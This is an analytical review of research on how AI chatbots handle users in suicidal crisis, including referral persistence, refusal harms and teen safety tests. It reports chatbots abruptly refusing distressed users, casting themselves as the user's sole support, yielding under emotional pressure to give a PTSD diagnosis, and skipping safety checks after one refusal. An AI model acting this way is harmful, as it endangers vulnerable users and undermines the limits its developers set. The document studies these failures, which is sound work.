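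Therapists have their own reasons to respect a client's autonomy. Pendse and colleagues describe several traditions, including person-centered therapy and motivational interviewing, in which the client is the authority on their own experience and the therapist helps them reflect. Informed consent in mental health care has also grown from a signed form into a continuing discussion of needs and limits. People in severe distress have often lost control of other parts of their lives, sometimes to the institutions that were supposed to help them, so having a say in their care can be part of recovery.

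A clinician in Tang and colleagues' study suggested asking a user in crisis which of two crisis services they would be more likely to contact. The question still directs the person toward help, but it leaves them a small decision, which she thought would remind them that they have some power over what happens.

The strongest argument for letting the user lead is disclosure, because a chatbot can't detect what people don't tell it. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 202 American adults with recent mental health concerns who had used AI for emotional support. About half had had suicidal thoughts in the past year, and 71% were in therapy, taking psychiatric medication or both.

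| Reason for turning to AI instead of a person | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Not wanting to burden or worry someone | 62.4% |
| Worry about judgment or misunderstanding | 53.0% |
| Professional support was unaffordable | 30.7% |
| Professional support was not available soon enough | 29.2% |
| Fear of what might happen after telling a professional | 21.3% |

One participant feared going into hospital because nobody else could look after a husband with Alzheimer's. Telling this person to see a professional doesn't solve that problem. If a chatbot took control as soon as someone mentioned suicide, users would again face some of the consequences they had turned to it to avoid, and they might stop mentioning suicide.

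Even when a chatbot lets users lead, they don't tell it everything. Yoo, Shi and colleagues, in *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Self-Management*, interviewed 17 people with diagnosed depression while they tried a chatbot based on GPT-4o. The participants valued a space free of judgment and wanted advice that fitted their circumstances, but they held back sensitive information to protect their privacy. Neither study compared what people disclose when they have more control with what they disclose when they have less, so the disclosure argument is plausible but untested.

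### What young adults asked for

Jeon and colleagues ran a two-day workshop in the summer of 2026 with 13 Asian, Black and Hispanic or Latino adults aged 18 to 24. The participants tried ChatGPT and then designed their own features. Three of the four teams produced conversation flows that let users set expectations and change direction, and one drew a chart that let the user click at several points to take a different path. Participants compared the ideal chatbot to a stone path leading to a garden, which guides people safely while leaving them free to explore possible solutions.

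Participants did not want the company to use user control as an excuse. They expected the chatbot to state its limits, suggest other help and encourage breaks during long conversations. One had asked ChatGPT for support with grief and received a list of techniques from cognitive behavioral therapy, then crisis resources several turns later. The group objected to a chatbot inviting people to confide and explaining only afterward what it can't do.

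The participants disagreed about how much the chatbot should do. One argued that imperfect support was better than none for young people who lack insurance or live with abusive families. Another wanted chatbots to avoid sustained conversations about mental health and direct people to human care as soon as possible. Under the workshop's guidelines, participants were supposed to avoid harmful topics in their test conversations. Four of the 13 had never or hardly ever used a chatbot for mental health. Their designs show what they wanted for stress, grief and family pressure, and they might choose differently for a suicidal crisis.

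### What a refusal feels like

Tang and colleagues surveyed 32 people who used general-purpose or companion chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals. They defined refusal as any reply in which a model declines to engage in the way the user expected, including by redirecting to another topic.

Users described shame, anger and loss. One said that when ChatGPT stopped discussing a subject, "I felt like I was losing a friend". Another was told to see a doctor while chatting about how alcohol affects people as they age. After that, he no longer felt the chatbot was on his side, and he wondered who might use what he had said. His account supports the disclosure argument, because a refusal over something harmless could make a person less willing to mention something serious.

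Gentle wording did not always help. One user came to prefer blunt refusals because she could recognize them. Soft refusals hid standard phrases in a reply that seemed warm, which made her doubt the rest of it. She also disliked referrals to the 988 crisis line, fearing that a call could bring the police to her door. A clinician said that a chatbot that only gave a number could make people feel it was "hanging up on them".

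Some users later changed their minds. The man who had felt he was losing a friend decided that ChatGPT had been right to tell him to get help, and wished he had listened sooner. He lived ten minutes from a hospital and crisis center, so the advice was unusually easy for him to follow.

The survey results are milder than the interviews. Participants rated refusal scenarios from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful), and the averages were near the midpoint of 4, at 3.64 for users and 4.07 for professionals. Across both groups, participants expected better effects in the long term (4.07) than in the short term (3.49). These ratings are opinions about scenarios drawn mostly from complaints in the news and on Reddit, and only 13 of the 32 users had experienced a refusal themselves. The study makes a good case that refusals can hurt, but it can't show how often they do or whether they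 leave people less safe.

People resent human intervention as well. One clinician said that clients often feel betrayed when she intervenes over their suicidal intent, and may threaten to tell her nothing more. She can then try to repair the relationship, but she thought a chatbot might not be able to.

### A name for the harm

Ni and Yang (2025), in *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, call this problem "abrupt refusal secondary harm", meaning psychological harm when a safety system cuts off an emotional conversation without any transition. In their account, a person confides in the chatbot, comes to feel safe with it, and then experiences the sudden change as rejection when they most need help. The person may feel ashamed and be less willing to seek help again, from software or from people.

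They base this on what happens when a therapist ends treatment without warning, which professional ethics treats as abandonment. They acknowledge that the comparison has limits because a chatbot and its user have no agreed goals and no professional accountability. They present no new data, and their main example is a single social media post. The harm is a reasonable hypothesis, but testing it requires a study that measures people's distress and help-seeking after different kinds of refusal.

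Their proposed remedy is a staged refusal. The chatbot explains its limits before any crisis. When risk appears, it acknowledges the user's feelings, says in plain language which rule applies, and explains that the limit is not the user's fault. It then offers two to four safe options, such as drafting a message to a trusted person or planning a call to a helpline, and works out the next step with the user. This seems kinder than a stock message, but a long sequence could waste time if someone is about to act, so emergency contacts would have to come at the start.

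### A model that stopped inviting people to go on

A chatbot can also withdraw without refusing anything. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, Judd, Vaz and colleagues tested OLMo-2-32b, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, without a consumer app. In July 2025, 43 clinicians and trainees played fictional clients who revealed seven risk factors one at a time, in varying order, including a past suicide attempt, past non-suicidal self-injury and hopelessness. After each of the model's 829 replies, the participant recorded whether the reply acknowledged the risk, showed empathy, encouraged the client to seek support, named a specific resource, and invited the client to say more.

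The model's replies almost always expressed empathy and encouraged clients to seek support, but only 41% named a specific resource and 14% invited the client to say more. Invitations became rarer as the conversation went on. For a message about past non-suicidal self-injury, the estimated chance of an invitation fell from about 5% at the first turn to 0.8% at the seventh.

Acknowledgment of risk moved the other way, with the odds rising by 62% roughly every two turns. For a message about past suicidal thoughts, the model acknowledged the risk 27% of the time at the first turn. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so the starting odds were 0.27/0.73, or 0.37. Three increases of 62% over six turns give:

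0.37 × 1.62³ ≈ 1.57

Odds of 1.57 equal a probability of about 61%. The model therefore became more likely to name the danger and less likely to ask about it. Someone confiding in it could feel that it was politely trying to end the conversation.

Judd and colleagues interpret the decline as withdrawal in response to risk, but their design can't separate risk from conversation length. Each message added one risk factor, so the seventh was always both the last and the riskiest. The model might offer fewer invitations late in any conversation, and a comparison with seven harmless messages would settle this. Invitations were also rare from the beginning, and the study covered only one model and five of the 5,040 possible orders of the risk factors. The result is worth checking for in other products, but it doesn't establish that chatbots in general withdraw from people at risk.

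### Are companies protecting users or themselves?

Kaveladze, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support*, argue that some major chatbots avoid people in crisis mainly to limit their developers' legal liability. The chatbots answer low-risk questions but respond to high-risk ones with a refusal or a standard referral to a crisis line. This could leave someone who has no other support alone in a crisis, and a teenager who mentions distress for the first time might take the referral as a sign not to try again.

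They want chatbots to behave more like the trained community helpers that QPR calls gatekeepers. The chatbot would ask directly about risk, keep talking during the referral, and look for help the person can realistically use, such as a local peer group. It could also let the user rehearse a call to a crisis line, while making clear that trained people are more reliable than software.

The critique is more convincing about the effects of avoidance than about the motive. It cites the RAND test as evidence of avoidance, but that test couldn't distinguish a cold refusal from a supportive conversation. Newer results are mixed. In DistressBench, the median model was usually compassionate but often did too little to calm the crisis. The motive is harder to establish because a company afraid of a lawsuit could easily write the same rule as one afraid of contributing to a death.

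The motive still matters for policy because, if fear of liability produces cold replies, changing the law could improve them. Kaveladze and colleagues suggest legal protection for developers who follow agreed guidelines. Seven of the 14 people who wrote the article worked for Microsoft at the time, and Microsoft would benefit from such protection. Two others work for LivingWorks, which trains people in suicide prevention. Tang and colleagues warn that laws requiring crisis referrals may encourage standard replies that are easy to defend but don't fit the person.

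### Why distress might justify stepping in

The case for user control depends on people being able to judge what is good for them, which severe distress makes harder. Pendse and colleagues cite research showing that people in distress find it harder to take in and reflect on new information, and jump to conclusions more easily. They may also be quicker to accept a statement as fact and act on it, especially if it seems to come from an authority. Someone in this state may steer the conversation toward whatever confirms their despair, and a chatbot that follows their lead would help them do so.

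Users also can't see how the software processes their words. A therapist normally begins by explaining their role, their methods and the limits of confidentiality. Many people first use a general-purpose assistant for something like programming, then drift into personal matters without any such explanation. In an earlier interview study that Pendse and colleagues describe, one user called ChatGPT's advice "pure science". A person who believes this is deciding based on a serious misunderstanding.

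Khawaja and Bélisle-Pipon (2023), in *Your robot therapist is not your therapist*, go further and argue that chatbots can reduce autonomy. In therapy, patient and therapist make decisions together, and the patient can question the therapist's reasons. A chatbot offers options without that exchange, and users may overestimate what it can do. Newer models discuss their suggestions much more fluently, but that fluency could make people more confident in bad advice. In Jeon and colleagues' 2026 study, several participants still didn't know when a chatbot would push back, and one assumed it would do so only over illegal requests.

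Varadarajan and colleagues found that people who had had suicidal thoughts in the past year reported about the same benefits from AI as other participants, but more reliance and more harmful experiences. The survey asked whether a chatbot had ever encouraged or normalized harmful behavior, discouraged the person from talking to others, or reinforced an unfounded belief. At least one had happened to 44% of those without active suicidal thoughts, 67% of those with them, and 19 of the 21 people who had stayed in a psychiatric hospital that year.

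The survey relied on participants' memories and can't show what caused the difference. Chatbots may respond worse to people in greater distress, or those people may have riskier conversations. In either case, a user's satisfaction is a poor indicator of their safety, and may be least reliable for the people in most danger.

Distress may make people worse at choosing, but it also makes them more likely to misread a refusal, so it doesn't clearly justify taking control away from them. Pendse and colleagues also cite evidence that distressed people tend to interpret neutral information as negative and about themselves. A clinician in Tang and colleagues' study said that a hopeless person might take a refusal to mean that even the AI didn't want to help.

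Pendse and colleagues don't recommend overriding the user as a general remedy. They propose that once a conversation turns to mental health, the chatbot explain its role and limits, ask what kind of support the person wants, and invite them to plan for a crisis while they are well. The plan would let the chatbot follow the person's considered wishes when their judgment is at its worst. The proposal is untested, and extra steps at the start could drive away people who came because a chatbot was easy to use.

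### Where the two sides disagree

Both sides accept that a chatbot should sometimes go against the user's wishes. Kaveladze and colleagues would have it recommend emergency care when appropriate, even if the user objects, and they accept stricter limits for younger children. Neither side wants a chatbot that flatters people, and users don't seem to either. Of the seven qualities of a reply that Varadarajan and colleagues asked about, participants rated honesty about uncertainty as the most important and emotional warmth as the least, with respectful pushback in between.

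The disagreement is about adults who are at risk but not in immediate danger, and who want to keep talking to the chatbot even after hearing the suggestion to contact a person. Kaveladze and colleagues say that these users should be able to continue the conversation if they consider it the best support they have. The clinicians whom Tang and colleagues interviewed generally favored referral to human care. One said that the chatbot should "just defer in that moment" because nobody can know how a user will interpret its words.

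Varadarajan and colleagues' survey shows why users' preferences aren't enough to decide how a chatbot should respond. Participants ranked six possible replies to someone who says they are thinking of killing themselves and partly want to. The most popular reply acknowledged the person and then gave standard crisis resources. Participants disagreed about immediately connecting the person to a human, which 22% ranked first and 25% ranked last. The researchers also scored preferences from −3 to +3, where positive scores indicate a preference for resources or a handover to a person and negative scores indicate a preference for continued engagement. The average was +1.30 among people with no suicidal thoughts in the past year, +0.54 among those with such thoughts, and +0.07 among those with two or more markers of risk.

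People at the highest risk were almost evenly split, while people at lower risk clearly preferred resources or a handover. Supporters of user control can explain this difference by arguing that people who have been through a crisis may know that a handover doesn't always help, while critics can argue that the crisis itself may make people avoid the help they need.

Part of the dispute is factual. If most people whom a chatbot turns away then contact another person, ending the conversation protects them from the chatbot's mistakes and does them little harm. If most contact nobody, ending it leaves them alone, and continuing is better unless the chatbot's replies do more harm than being alone. The rest of the dispute is moral, because people who agree on all the facts could still disagree about how much weight to give a choice that an adult makes in severe distress.

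## What happens when the user declines help, argues or changes the subject?

Many chatbot safety tests check whether the chatbot recommends help. In a real conversation, the user may then refuse, and the chatbot has to repeat the recommendation, ask why, or drop the subject. In late 2026, two research teams tested this stage. One had a simulated user refuse help up to ten times. The other repeated one conversation with one simulated teenager, varying only how the teenager replied.

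### Why people turn help down

Psychologists call refusing or avoiding available help "help negation". They also use the term for a pattern in surveys, where people with more severe suicidal thoughts say they are less likely to seek help. *Suicidal ideation and help-negation* (Deane, Wilson and Ciarrochi, 2001) found this pattern in a non-clinical sample of university students, and *Can hopelessness and adolescents' beliefs and attitudes about seeking help* (Wilson, Deane and Ciarrochi, 2005) later found it among adolescents.

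Wilson and Deane (2010), in *Help-Negation and Suicidal Ideation*, surveyed 302 Australian students aged 18 to 25. Those with more suicidal ideation were less inclined to turn to friends, family or professionals, and more inclined to turn to no one. The pattern was stronger among students with more symptoms of depression, except for turning to professionals.

Nobody has fully explained why people at risk of self-harm decline help. *Social comparison of mental health deliberate self injury and help negation* (2023) lists the explanations researchers have tried, including hopelessness, bad experiences of help, stigma, shame, and worries about treatment and confidentiality, and concludes that they don't explain the whole pattern. Another idea is that suicidal distress itself makes people avoid problems and think less flexibly. A chatbot could answer a specific fear with information, but that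 may do little for someone whose state of mind makes every option look useless.

Help negation isn't universal either. *Suicide Risk Help-Seeking Among Middle- to Old-Age Adults*, a research review, found that suicidal thoughts, plans and attempts were associated with more help-seeking in middle-aged and older adults. Both this and the student findings can be true, because the student surveys asked young people what they intended to do, and people in more distress also have more reason to get help and more relatives urging them to.

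An online survey in Japan suggests that refusal might be common. *AI or Human Support for Suicide Prevention* asked 1,024 adults with high distress whether they would use a crisis chat service when feeling suicidal. About 75% intended to use neither a human service nor an AI one, and only 3.9% would use AI but not a human. The question was about a dedicated crisis service, though, and people may feel differently about an assistant they already use every day.

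Some users decline help for practical reasons. For *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) collected written accounts from 53 Americans who had turned to AI in a mental health crisis. More than half had never tried a helpline. In 40% of the accounts, the crisis began with a painful event in a relationship, such as a bereavement, a partner's infidelity or a family fight. One person's only support was a boyfriend, who was also the problem. If a chatbot tells this person to contact someone they trust, it may be sending them back to him.

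### Seventeen chatbots and up to ten refusals

For *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 general-purpose chatbots from eight companies, 150 with each chatbot. They accessed the models through an API and gave them no extra instructions. Each conversation had three phases.

In the first phase, the simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts with one of 15 opening lines that clinicians had adapted from the C-SSRS. Five lines expressed a passive wish to be dead, five expressed active thoughts without a plan, and five expressed an intention to act. If the reply contained no referral, the user tried another line of the same severity.

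In the second phase, the user declined the referral and asked to keep talking to the chatbot, or said that nobody else would understand. The user kept refusing until the chatbot replied without a referral, up to a limit of ten refusals. Nepal and colleagues call the number of refusals that a chatbot answered with another referral its "persistence". They counted any suggestion to contact a person or service, or to be near someone, as a referral.

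In the third phase, the user asked to talk about something else and chatted about medieval history for ten more messages, whatever the chatbot replied.

The chatbots' first replies were almost the same. Of these replies, 99.7% included a referral, nearly always to a specific service, and 73% also asked about the user's safety. After the first refusal, the chatbots differed widely from one another. Gemini 3.7 Flash was the most persistent and kept recommending help through an average of 9.94 refusals, while Claude Opus 5.5 was the least persistent, with an average of 0.01. Eight of the chatbots dropped the referral after a single refusal in at least half of their conversations. In 27% of all conversations, the chatbot was still recommending help after the tenth refusal.

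A mean of 0.01 over 150 conversations implies that Claude Opus 5.5 sustained only one or two refusals in total. In 50 of those conversations, the user opened by saying they intended to die, usually that day. Treating one refusal as final is much harder to defend in those cases than when the user has expressed a passive wish to be dead.

Across all the chatbots, severity had only a modest effect on persistence, but it had a larger effect on whether a chatbot mentioned outside help again after the user changed the subject.

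| What the user disclosed | Mean refusals sustained | Conversations where the referral returned after the subject changed |
|---|---|---|
| Passive wish to be dead | 3.01 | 40.0% |
| Active thoughts | 3.30 | 52.6% |
| Intention to act | 4.27 | 68.4% |

The paper reports that intent multiplied the odds of a chatbot returning to the referral by about 10, but the table gives a ratio of about 3.2 (odds of 0.684/0.316 = 2.16 for intent and 0.400/0.600 = 0.67 for passive thoughts). The higher figure compares each chatbot with itself, while the table pools them all. Some chatbots nearly always returned to the referral and others almost never did, so pooling them hides part of the effect of severity on the rest.

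### Referring and asking are separate behaviors

These results for eight of the 17 chatbots show that a chatbot can stop recommending outside help and still check whether the user is in danger, and that one can repeat a crisis number ten times without asking the user anything.

| Chatbot | Still referring after ten refusals | Replies to refusals that asked about safety | Referral returned after the subject changed | Replies after the change that asked about safety |
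|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.3% | 2.0% | 99.3% | 0.7% |
| Grok 4.7 | 91.3% | 11.0% | 82.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66.0% | 97.0% | 89.3% | 90.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 20.7% | 99.2% | 54.7% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0% | 50.3% | 4.7% | 0.5% |
| ChatGPT default model | 0.0% | 98.4% | 34.0% | 1.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.0% | 83.5% | 1.3% | 0.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0% | 100.0% | 76.0% | 22.7% |

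The first and third columns of figures are shares of conversations, and the other two are shares of replies.

In one conversation, Claude Opus 5 gave crisis lines for the United States and Britain. When the user declined, the chatbot promised to stay and asked whether the user was safe, but it gave no further referral. This second reply would pass a test that counted only safety questions but fail one that counted only referrals.

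Advice to keep away from anything the user could use to hurt themselves varied just as widely. It appeared in 97% of GPT-5.6 Luna's replies to refusals and in none of Grok 4.7's, although both chatbots were highly persistent with referrals.

Persistence is also a crude measure, because the phase ended at the first reply without a referral. A chatbot that would have returned to the subject two replies later would score the same as one that would never have raised it again. Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both stopped referring early, but after the subject changed, Claude brought up outside help again in 76% of conversations and DeepSeek in 1.3%.

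It is hard to say what a chatbot should do when the user changes the subject. GPT-5.6 Luna asked about safety in 91% of its replies during the history conversation. That seems right if the user has just announced an intention to die, but tiresome if they mentioned a passing wish not to wake up. The user may also be changing the subject as a distraction, which can be a sensible way to get through a bad hour. Under the VERA-MH guide, a chatbot is marked down for repeating its question when risk hasn't increased. Nepal and colleagues don't break these safety questions down by severity, so we can't tell from their results whether Luna distinguished between the two situations.

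### When the chatbot becomes the support

Chatbots that stopped making referrals sooner were also more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support. The rank correlation between persistence and this behavior was −0.80, where −1 means that the two rankings are exactly opposite and 0 means that they are unrelated. When the researchers looked only at each chatbot's reply to the first refusal, it was −0.74.

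This conflicts with gatekeeper training such as QPR, which is meant to connect the person with help. It also makes dropping the referral riskier, because a user who says that nobody else understands them may take a warm reply that doesn't mention other people as agreement.

The correlation deserves some caution. The scripted user kept asking to go on talking, so a reply without a referral would probably offer the chatbot's company. It is hard to distinguish that from claiming the role of supporter. The human coder and the LLM that coded the replies agreed on this behavior 84% of the time, the lowest rate for any behavior in the analysis. When another LLM coded a sample of replies, it found the behavior less than half as often, and its ranking of the chatbots only loosely matched the original. The 17 chatbots also aren't fully independent, since 12 of them come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

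Of 8,818 replies that urged the user to seek help, only 173 (2.0%) asked what was stopping them from seeking it. The most persistent chatbots wrote most of the 8,818 replies, and Gemini 3.7 Flash alone wrote about 17%, so the 2.0% mainly describes chatbots that repeat themselves. Even the best chatbot, GLM 5.3, asked in only 12% of its replies to refusals. Someone trained in QPR is supposed to persuade, which is difficult without knowing what the person objects to.

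### Newer versions gave up sooner

Nepal and colleagues tested two consecutive versions of five chatbots, and the newer version was less persistent in all five pairs. The drops were large only for OpenAI's models. GPT-5.6 Sol was still referring users to help after ten refusals in 55% of conversations, compared with 26% for GPT-6 Sol. For the cheaper Luna models, the share fell from 66% to 21%. Both Claude models started close to zero, so they could not fall much. Gemini Flash's mean fell from 9.94 refusals to 9.33, partly because the newer version sometimes returned an empty reply. Without those conversations, the means were 10.00 and 9.75.

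The newer versions aren't necessarily less safe. The newer OpenAI and Claude models asked about safety in at least 97% of their replies to refusals. GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were also more likely than their predecessors to return to the referral after the user changed the subject. One possible explanation for the differences between versions is that developers have tried to make their models less repetitive, since users complain about stock referrals, but the data can't confirm this. The results show that a developer can't assume a new version will handle a refusal the way the old one did.

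### The same teenager, answering differently

Nepal and colleagues gave every chatbot the same refusals. In November 2026, researchers at Stanford University and Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, published *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which varied the user's behavior instead. Clinicians wrote 106 scenarios about teenagers aged 13 to 17, and the researchers expanded them into 983 versions. An LLM played the teenager in 32,555 conversations of up to 20 exchanges with 18 chatbot configurations, again without using the consumer apps.

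The method depends on branching. When a chatbot suggested outside help, for example, the software copied the conversation up to that point, and the teenager agreed in one copy and declined in the other. Everything before the split was identical, so a consistent difference afterward would come from the teenager's answer. The researchers did the same when a chatbot set a limit, which the teenager could accept, approach from another angle or push back against emotionally. They also varied how much the teenager disclosed, from a plain statement to a flat denial.

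Each chatbot went through the scenarios with and without a "teen-aware prompt". These background instructions gave the user's age range and told the model to put safety first, encourage support from trusted people, discourage emotional dependence, and send anyone in immediate danger to crisis support. An LLM judge then scored each conversation against whichever of 22 safety criteria applied.

| Area | Failures without the prompt | Failures with the prompt |
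|---|---|---|
| Acute harm and safeguarding | 37.1% | 24.5% |
| Medical and therapeutic boundaries | 47.4% | 32.0% |
| AI identity and relationships | 51.8% | 14.3% |
| All criteria | 43.3% | 24.9% |

These rates are worst cases, because a chatbot failed a criterion if it failed in any branch of the scenario. When the branches are considered separately, the failure rate without the prompt was 19.9% when the teenager accepted help and 23.7% when the teenager declined it.

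The prompt hardly helped with self-harm signals. The chatbot's failure rate stayed at 52% for recognizing indirect suicide risk when the teenager never mentions suicide, and near 75% for checking for suicidal intent and injury after recent self-harm. The prompt helped more with emotional dependence, where failures fell from 54% to 15%.

The contrast probably has two causes. First, the prompt includes an instruction to avoid emotional dependence but, as Mock and colleagues describe it, none to look for hidden suicide risk or ask about a recent injury. Second, both self-harm criteria are pass or fail, while the one on dependence allows a partial pass. Most of the improvement on dependence was therefore in partial passes, which rose from 42% to 67%, while full passes rose only from about 4% to 18%.

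### What happened when the teenager pushed back

Emotional pressure from the teenager weakened several of the chatbots' limits. This table shows how much the failure rate rose, in percentage points, compared with when the teenager accepted the limit.

| Criterion | Without the prompt | With the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Helping with substance misuse | 11.9 | 4.0 |
| Diagnosing a mental health condition | 11.8 | 9.9 |
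| Giving personal medication advice | 9.7 | 7.7 |
| Diagnosing a physical condition | 7.3 | 4.5 |

None of these criteria concerns detecting self-harm. The results show that pressure can wear down a chatbot's limits, but not that the chatbot becomes worse at noticing suicidal thoughts when the user argues.

In one conversation, a simulated 16-year-old described nightmares about a relative who used to hit them, and asked whether this was PTSD. Claude Sonnet 5.5 answered that it couldn't diagnose anyone and suggested ways to raise the nightmares with the teenager's therapist. The teenager refused to involve anyone else and kept asking. The chatbot apologized for referring them elsewhere, then moved closer to an answer with no dramatic change from one reply to the next, and eventually told the teenager that PTSD was likely.

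Part of the effect may come from the number of attempts, since a teenager who pushes back gives the chatbot several more chances to fail than one who accepts a limit and stops asking. The result is still realistic, because persistent users also make more attempts. Reframing a request, for example by giving it an innocent-sounding purpose, can also weaken safeguards, as the tests of Ash showed.

Declining outside help had a narrower effect. Without the prompt, it raised failures on emotional dependence by 17.6 percentage points, with increases in 17 of the 18 chatbots. With the prompt, the increase was only 1.6 points. The first result fits the finding by Nepal and colleagues that chatbots drift into the role of supporter when a user turns other people down, and the second suggests that a short instruction may prevent much of that drift. But a teenager who has just refused all other help is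 also a harder case under the emotional dependence criterion, because the chatbot is supposed to reduce the user's reliance on it.

Among the eight models in both studies, persistence with referrals was a poor guide to how well a model handled acute harm. Grok 4.7 and GPT-5.6 Luna tended to keep referring users, yet without the prompt they failed 44% and 23% of the acute-harm criteria in SAFE-Teen. GLM 5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 tended to stop referring them early, and failed 51% and 27%. The comparison is rough because the studies used different users and settings. Still, it gives companies little reason to expect that making a chatbot repeat referrals more often would make it safer overall.

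### Noticing a risk without planning a response

Nine of the chatbots in SAFE-Teen save the reasoning they produce before each reply. Mock and colleagues used an LLM to check whether the reasoning at the point where a criterion first applied identified the risk and included a plan to take the actions the criterion required.

| What the saved reasoning contained | Replies that failed |
|---|---|
| Risk not recognized | 66% |
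| Risk recognized, but not all required actions planned | 58% |
| Risk recognized and all required actions planned | 14% |

Recognizing the risk barely helped on its own. Similarly, Goel and colleagues had found that adding labels describing what a post contained often made risky replies more common. In 6% of cases, the model's reasoning identified the risk but then put off or skipped a required step, and 68% of those replies failed. The reason given was almost always that the teenager had already refused help. The models treated a refusal of one kind of help as a reason to stop taking other steps, such as asking about self-harm.

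When a model failed to flag a warning sign, it had also usually repeated the detail in its reasoning without connecting it to any risk. Clinicians had marked details in the teenagers' messages that should raise concern. At the opening message, the reasoning treated such a detail as a safety concern 69% of the time, mentioned it without connecting it to any risk 30% of the time, and left it out 1% of the time. After the teenager disclosed something in full, the share treated as a safety concern rose to 89%.

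The gap between 58% and 14% is partly to be expected, because LLMs checked both the plan and the reply against the same criteria, and a model that plans the right steps will usually carry them out. Cases that prompt a complete plan may also be the easy ones. Telling a model to write a fuller plan would be easy to try, but it might not bring the failure rate down to 14%, because saved reasoning may leave out things that influenced the reply.

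### What scripted users and bare models leave out

The user in the refusal audit followed a script and refused every time, whatever the chatbot wrote. A reply that might have persuaded a real person therefore counted the same as one that would have driven them away, and a chatbot that asked about barriers didn't get a proper answer. The audit can measure how long chatbots keep trying, but not whether trying works. The user also had no age, history or circumstances, and all the conversations were in English.

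SAFE-Teen's simulated teenagers could respond to what the chatbot wrote, which makes them more lifelike. Clinicians rated the simulator "very realistic" in 7 of 12 assessments and "mostly realistic" in the other 5, but no teenagers checked it. The automated judge matched the clinicians' majority view 91% of the time, but most of that agreement was about whether a criterion applied. Only 58 comparisons tested how it scored replies, and agreement on those was moderate (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.66). The clinicians also disagreed among themselves, for example over whether to ask about risk proactively or avoid introducing worries the teenager hadn't raised.

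Both teams tested models outside consumer apps. Judging by Transluce's comparison, replies in a consumer chatbot would probably be about as safe. But an app might also show a crisis banner throughout the conversation, and then it would matter less if the model stopped mentioning a crisis line. An app for teenagers may also have its own instructions, which the teen-aware prompt only approximates.

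### How persistent should a chatbot be?

A first refusal is often not final, according to two randomized trials with real people. Both tested whether a brief automated message could persuade reluctant participants to contact a crisis service.

*Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment* (Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock, 2019) studied users of Koko, a peer-support app, whose posts software and moderators had flagged as signs of a crisis. Everyone saw a list of crisis services. The app then asked half of them how likely they were to use one, and only 22% chose "very likely". Those who gave any other answer could pick their reasons from a menu and read a short response to each.

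| Reason for not using a crisis service | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Just want to chat | 53.1% |
| Don't want the police called | 42.5% |
| Thoughts are too intense | 30.7% |
| Don't trust professionals | 19.7% |
| Don't have a phone | 13.7% |

Someone who was afraid of the police, for instance, could read that fewer than 1% of calls lead to emergency visits. About 11 hours later, 48.9% of the group that got these questions reported having used a crisis service, compared with 39.8% of the control group. Only 41% of participants answered the follow-up, and if everyone who didn't answer had used no service, the figures would be 20.5% and 16.1%. The outcome is also self-reported, and Morris co-founded the company. But participants were randomly assigned, and even among those who had said they were not likely to use a service, 43% later reported using one.

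*Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* (Van der Burgt et al., 2024), a Dutch trial, had less encouraging results. It recruited people whose answers to an online self-test indicated severe suicidal thoughts and who had little interest in contacting the helpline. Everyone gave a reason for their reluctance. One group then read a message tailored to that reason, with quotations from counselors and a past help-seeker, and the other read standard advice. Among the 772 people who finished, 33.1% of those who read the tailored message clicked through to the helpline, compared with 35.7% of those who read standard advice, a difference that could easily be chance. The tailored message did slightly raise people's stated likelihood of calling later, from 2.55 to 2.78 on a five-point scale.

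The two trials may have had different results because the Koko control group was never asked about barriers, while both Dutch groups were. Asking may help more than the response that follows, because it makes people think about their reasons. The Koko result may also partly reflect people reporting what they thought was expected of them. Either way, about a third of the Dutch participants clicked the helpline link within minutes of saying they were reluctant, so it makes sense to offer help more than once.

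That is an argument against dropping the referral after one refusal, but it doesn't justify repeating it ten times. Neither trial kept repeating the same recommendation, and no study has measured how doing so affects a person in crisis. The users Tang and colleagues interviewed resented stock referrals. People who feel ignored can close the chatbot, and then it can no longer ask about safety or offer anything else.

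The level of danger seems the best basis for deciding how the chatbot should respond. For a teenager in immediate danger of suicide, Mock and colleagues expect a chatbot to give a crisis line or emergency service in its next reply and to keep encouraging help until the teenager is safe. A chatbot that encourages help once and moves on doesn't get a full pass. The same rule seems right for an adult who says they intend to die that day, and the chatbot can easily end each reply with a crisis number while it keeps asking questions. For someone with a passive wish to be dead, the chatbot could accept the refusal, ask what puts them off getting help, and mention help again later or if the danger rises.

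When the chatbot mentions help again, it should offer something new. For example, it should tell a person who fears a police visit how rare those visits are, and give someone whose partner is the problem the name of somebody else to contact. Nepal and colleagues found no chatbot that combined persistence, attention to safety, openness about its limits and curiosity about the user's reasons. Nobody has shown that such a chatbot would get more people to accept help, and tests with a scripted user who always refuses can't show this.

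## What changes over a long conversation?

The refusal tests lasted a few dozen messages at most, but some people confide in a chatbot for months. Over that time, a user's risk can grow even if no single message would alarm a reader.

Suppose a user asks for help with sleep, mentions a few days later that they've stopped seeing friends, says the next week that their family would manage fine without them, and then asks for help writing an ad to rehome their dog. Each message has an innocent explanation, and a competent chatbot can answer each one well, but together they suggest that the user is preparing to die.

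The user chooses the subject, so the conversation won't return to an earlier remark about family unless the chatbot brings it up. Chatbots also tend to agree with users and match their tone, so they can base later replies on a user's bleak view of the future. As the conversation gets longer, earlier remarks have less influence on the chatbot's replies.

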